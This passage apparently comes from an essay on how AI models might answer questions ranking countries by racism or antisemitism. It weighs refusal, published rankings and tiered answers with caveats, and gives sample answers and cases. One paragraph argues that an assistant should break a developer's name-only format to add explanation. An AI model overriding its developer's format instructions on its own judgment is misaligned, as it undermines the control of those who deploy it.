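| Four refusals in 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare, but the improvement in the second row was not statistically significant. The reasons were also generic, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information. Explaining what is wrong with a particular ranking might work better.

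Supporters of declining can reply that user satisfaction is a poor guide, since users in this study were more satisfied with false answers than with honest refusals. They can also point out that every question in the study had a known answer, so refusing withheld information, but "What are the ten most racist countries?" has no known answer. This is a good reason not to produce the list, but the assistant can still explain why the list would be unsound and report the differences that are clear.

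### Giving the published ranking with its source and limits

An assistant can give a published ranking along with its source, date and limits. The user gets the ranking they asked for and can check it. The assistant also avoids making its own judgement, which might rely on stereotypes.

A numbered list makes claims that its source may not support. In the PISA mathematics results, for example, Chetverikov and colleagues found that Germany could be anywhere from 7th to 24th when they allowed for uncertainty in the whole table at once, but a numbered list gives it one place. The published limits may also leave out the worst problem. Those for Fisher's map left out that its two highest scores came from swapped codes.

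Readers may also miss limits that come after the list. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, asked 300 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and choose the more helpful one. They blurred the text so that people had to move a mouse over the words to read them. People skipped the later parts of the answers disproportionately often. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the eyes and mouse movements of 59 people reading chatbot answers and found that they concentrated on the early part, especially in long answers.

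Neither study tested caveats. People choosing between two answers can stop reading once they prefer one, but someone who wants to know about racism in a particular country may read on. Reading habits also varied widely, and some readers in Chang and colleagues' study barely looked at the answers.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested disclaimer placement directly and found no significant effect. The 52 participants read advice that had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer, then rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, compared with 3.40 for the bold one, so the question can't have measured influence very well. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

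*The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* cites research suggesting that a warning label works better immediately after a false headline than beside it. But readers can stop partway through a list of ten countries and miss a warning at the end, which is harder to do with a one-line headline. An assistant can avoid this by putting the caveat in the same sentence as the figure, as in "51% of Jordanians objected to neighbours of a different race, but the survey's word for 'race' may mean something else there".

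### Giving tiers and naming the measure

A third policy is to sort countries into tiers and say what the survey measured. The assistant then reports only the differences and ordering that the data support.

One objection to tiers is that they depend on a choice about how much bias is plausible, and a different choice can merge two of them. A published ranking has an author who is accountable for it, while the assistant's tiers may not have been published anywhere. The assistant can reduce this problem by including the scores, so that the user can redraw the tiers, and by naming only the countries that are clearly high or low.

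Critics could also object that qualifying every country's result would bury the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that more detail about uncertainty doesn't always make people more careful. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some the uncertain words shaded in red. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, and the scores for each step made them less likely to check other sources. None of the three reliably made people's answers more accurate.

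A few well-chosen qualifications may therefore work better than one for every country. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out. They showed 210 people recordings of the exchange and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece. People who saw the AI's usual messages but not the board accepted 78% of the wrong choices. When the AI described its choice precisely and expressed doubt only about the wrong ones, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

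The researchers could place the doubt well because they knew which choices were wrong. Placing it according to the model's own uncertainty could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty was only slightly better than a coin toss at telling wrong choices from right ones. An assistant discussing countries should therefore base its warnings on documented facts, such as swapped codes or a gap smaller than the margin of error, rather than on the model's uncertainty.

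The best default is to group countries into tiers and name the measure used, because the alternatives suit fewer questions. An assistant should decline only the part of a question that has no answer, and give a published ranking only when the user asks about that ranking.

### An answer to "What are the ten most racist countries?"

The answer below follows that default.

> No survey can support a list of the ten most racist countries, but surveys can distinguish a few countries whose results are far apart. Many of these lists use a question about whether people would object to neighbours of a different race. On a 2013 world map of the answers, covering 81 countries and territories, Jordan (51%) and India (44%) had the highest shares once two errors are corrected. In Britain, the United States and much of Latin America, the share was below 5%. Some of the answers were more than 20 years old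 by then, and "race" may mean different things in different languages. Some Indians, for example, may have been thinking of caste. Some lists still put Hong Kong and Bangladesh first, at about 72%, because the data had "yes" and "no" the wrong way round. The correct figures are about 27% and 28%. A 2019 review of hiring experiments in nine Western countries gives a different picture. Employers favoured white applicants in all nine, and the bias was strongest in France, followed by Sweden, although fewer than 5% of Swedes objected to neighbours of another race. A new survey that asked about specific groups, with wording tested in each language, could change the results for Jordan and India.

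The opening sentence corrects the assumption in the question, so someone who stops there won't come away with a false list. The second paragraph names the measure before any country, which makes it harder to quote "Jordan, 51%" as a measure of racism in general.

The answer names two countries at the top because they are the only ones above 40%. A top ten would require ranking places such as Bangladesh and Hong Kong, whose figures are too close to separate. The answer also avoids calling Jordan worse than India. If the Jordanian sample was about 1,200 people, sampling error could account for 3.6 of the 7.9 points between them. A bias of just over 4 points would account for the rest, and the difference between race and caste could easily produce a bias that large.

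The swapped codes get their own paragraph because the user may have seen the wrong figures or may soon find them. Correcting a known falsehood in advance is one of five rules for communicating evidence that *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* takes from earlier work by Blastland and colleagues. The others are to inform rather than persuade, to offer balance without false balance, to disclose uncertainties, and to state the quality of the evidence.

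The answer includes the hiring experiments because "racist" can refer to what people do as well as what they think. The last sentence identifies the kind of study that could change the answer.

### An answer to "Which European country is the most antisemitic?"

Surveys support a more direct reply here, because several of them have measured the same attitude.

> In the latest large survey of attitudes to Jews, the highest scores in Europe were in Russia (62%), Cyprus (58%), Bosnia (57%) and Montenegro (57%), but they are too close together to tell which is really highest. The survey, run in 103 countries and territories in 2024 by the ADL, a Jewish civil rights organisation, measured the share of adults who said that at least 6 of 11 negative statements about Jews were true. Sweden had the lowest share, at 5%. The Russian figure is the least reliable of the four, because the ADL found 26%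 there in 2023, before it changed the answer options, and the war in Ukraine repeatedly interrupted the later interviews. If the next ADL survey finds a much lower figure for Russia, the high 2024 result probably came from how that survey was done. There is more agreement about Greece, which scored 50% in the ADL's survey and 48% in a separate one in 2019–20 that also asked about feelings towards Jews. Poland and Hungary both scored 42% in that separate survey. Violence follows a different pattern. Researchers at Tel Aviv University recorded 190 major violent incidents against Jews in Britain in 2018 and 2019, or about 6 for every 10,000 Jews living there, and 5 in Hungary, or about 0.5 per 10,000.

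The user asked for one country, but the answer names four and gives the reason in the next sentence. With 500 interviews in each country, the margin of error on the difference between two countries is about 6 points, and Russia is only 4 or 5 points ahead of the others. The first sentence also states that the scores are about attitudes, so readers learn this even if they don't reach the paragraph on violence.

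The survey's general weaknesses affect all four countries, but only the Russian figure comes with a specific warning, because a jump from 26% to 62% in about a year is a reason to doubt it. Leaving Russia out would be a form of refusal, since it had the highest score. Greece is included because a second survey, with different questions, found almost the same share.

The answer gives both a count and a rate for violence because Britain has about three times as many Jews as Hungary. It includes the dates of those figures because they predate the war in Gaza, and a reader who wants to know where Jews are safest today would need more recent ones.

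### When the user insists on one name

If a user replies, "Just give me one name," the assistant can name the country along with the measure, as in "Russia, in the ADL's 2024 survey, but only just ahead of Cyprus."

The ranking is also a reasonable guess at the true order within that survey. If sampling error were the only problem, Russia would have about an 84% chance of truly having the highest share among the four countries. With the larger sampling error that Pew Research Center calculated for its German survey, the chance falls to about 68%. Bias could lower it further, so "probably Russia" would be a fair answer about the survey but too strong about actual attitudes in Europe.

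If a developer's instructions allow only a country's name as the reply, "Which country is the most racist?" has no accurate answer, because there is no room to say which measure was used. The assistant should say so, even though this breaks the format. A developer who wants only a name should ask a narrower question, such as which country scored highest on the corrected 2013 map.

### A traveller who has to decide

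Suppose a Jewish woman is choosing between holidays in Britain and Hungary and asks which is more antisemitic. A refusal would give her no information to help her decide. Ranking the countries only on attitudes could mislead her, because Hungary looks far worse than Britain on attitudes but far better on recorded violence. The assistant should ask what she is worried about, or cover both attitudes and violence.

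Rough figures can help. The counts in the answer above work out to about one major incident a week for every 160,000 Jews in Britain and one for every two million in Hungary. In both countries, a week's visit carried a small risk of serious violence, although the rate in Britain was about 13 times as high.

The assistant should tell her that these figures leave out threats and insults, which are more common than major violence, and include attacks on property as well as people. Someone who wears visible religious symbols faces a higher risk than the average resident, and a tourist goes to different places from residents. The assistant should also say that the figures are from 2018–19 and suggest checking current travel advice and asking Jewish organisations in both countries. It should name these sources explicitly because Villavicencio and colleagues found that detailed uncertainty scores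 made people check less.

Playing down a risk is worse than exaggerating it, because a traveler may get hurt rather than just miss a holiday. So the assistant should mention a specific, recent danger, such as a series of attacks near a synagogue, on weaker evidence than it would need to rank two countries.

### A spreadsheet with no room for notes

An AI agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, may have to fill in a "Racism score" column for 60 countries in a spreadsheet. The column leaves no room for an explanation, and someone may later sort it or use it in a formula. Models also tend to leave out caveats when they pass results on. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) warns that chatbots may summarise studies in broader terms than the findings justify.

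The heading is the best place for the measure, because it stays with the numbers when someone copies the column.

| Heading | Jordan | Hong Kong | Country with no survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism score | 51.4 | 71.8 | 0 |
| Object to neighbours of a different race, % (World Values Survey, corrected) | 51.4 | 26.8 | (blank) |

The zero in the first row would make a country with no survey look like the least racist in the world. A blank cell may break a formula, but people notice that more easily than a wrong number, which can go through every later calculation undetected.

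A second column for the year of each survey would be better still. If the agent can't add a column or change the heading, it should leave the cells blank and explain why in its report to the user. If it has been told never to leave a cell blank, it can write "no comparable data". If the user needs only broad groups, "high" and "low" are safer than percentages, because nobody can sort them into a false ranking from 1 to 60.

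### A user looking for ammunition

Someone may ask for statistics that prove Hungarians are antisemites, perhaps to use against a Hungarian colleague. The figures are public, and journalists, teachers and Hungarians have good reasons to want them. The assistant usually can't tell who is asking, so it should give everyone the same figures and explain that they don't prove Hungarians are antisemites.

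The survey doesn't show what any particular Hungarian thinks. Even if 42% of Hungarians are antisemitic, most are not. Someone who judges a colleague by his country's average is judging him by his group, as prejudiced people do. An assistant can say this briefly without accusing the user of anything.

The user can copy the figure and drop the rest, but this is harder when one sentence gives both shares: "About four in ten Hungarians held antisemitic views in 2019–20, and about six in ten did not." The assistant can also add a comparison the user didn't ask for, such as Greece's higher score or Hungary's low number of recorded attacks. Blastland and colleagues' rule to inform and not persuade is useful here, because this user wants only the figures that make Hungarians look worst.

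The assistant should not help anyone use the figures to attack people. For example, it should not write a message telling a colleague that he must be an antisemite because he is Hungarian. Even if the national figure is accurate, the message would use it to abuse a person.

### A comparison the data do support

An assistant asked whether Greeks are more antisemitic than Swedes can say that they are, on average, in both the ADL's survey and Kovács and Fischer's.

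With 500 interviews in each country, sampling error could account for about 5 of the 45 points between the two countries in the ADL's survey. For the countries to be equally prejudiced, bias would have to account for the other 40. Swedes may well hide some prejudice from interviewers, but nearly half of them would have to be hiding it to explain the difference.

An assistant that opened with "antisemitism exists in every country, and surveys have limitations" would make a solid finding sound doubtful. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that such vague wording would also lower the reader's trust in the figures without good reason. Because the question could refer to behaviour, the reply should also say that the surveys measured what people think of Jews, not how often anyone attacks them.
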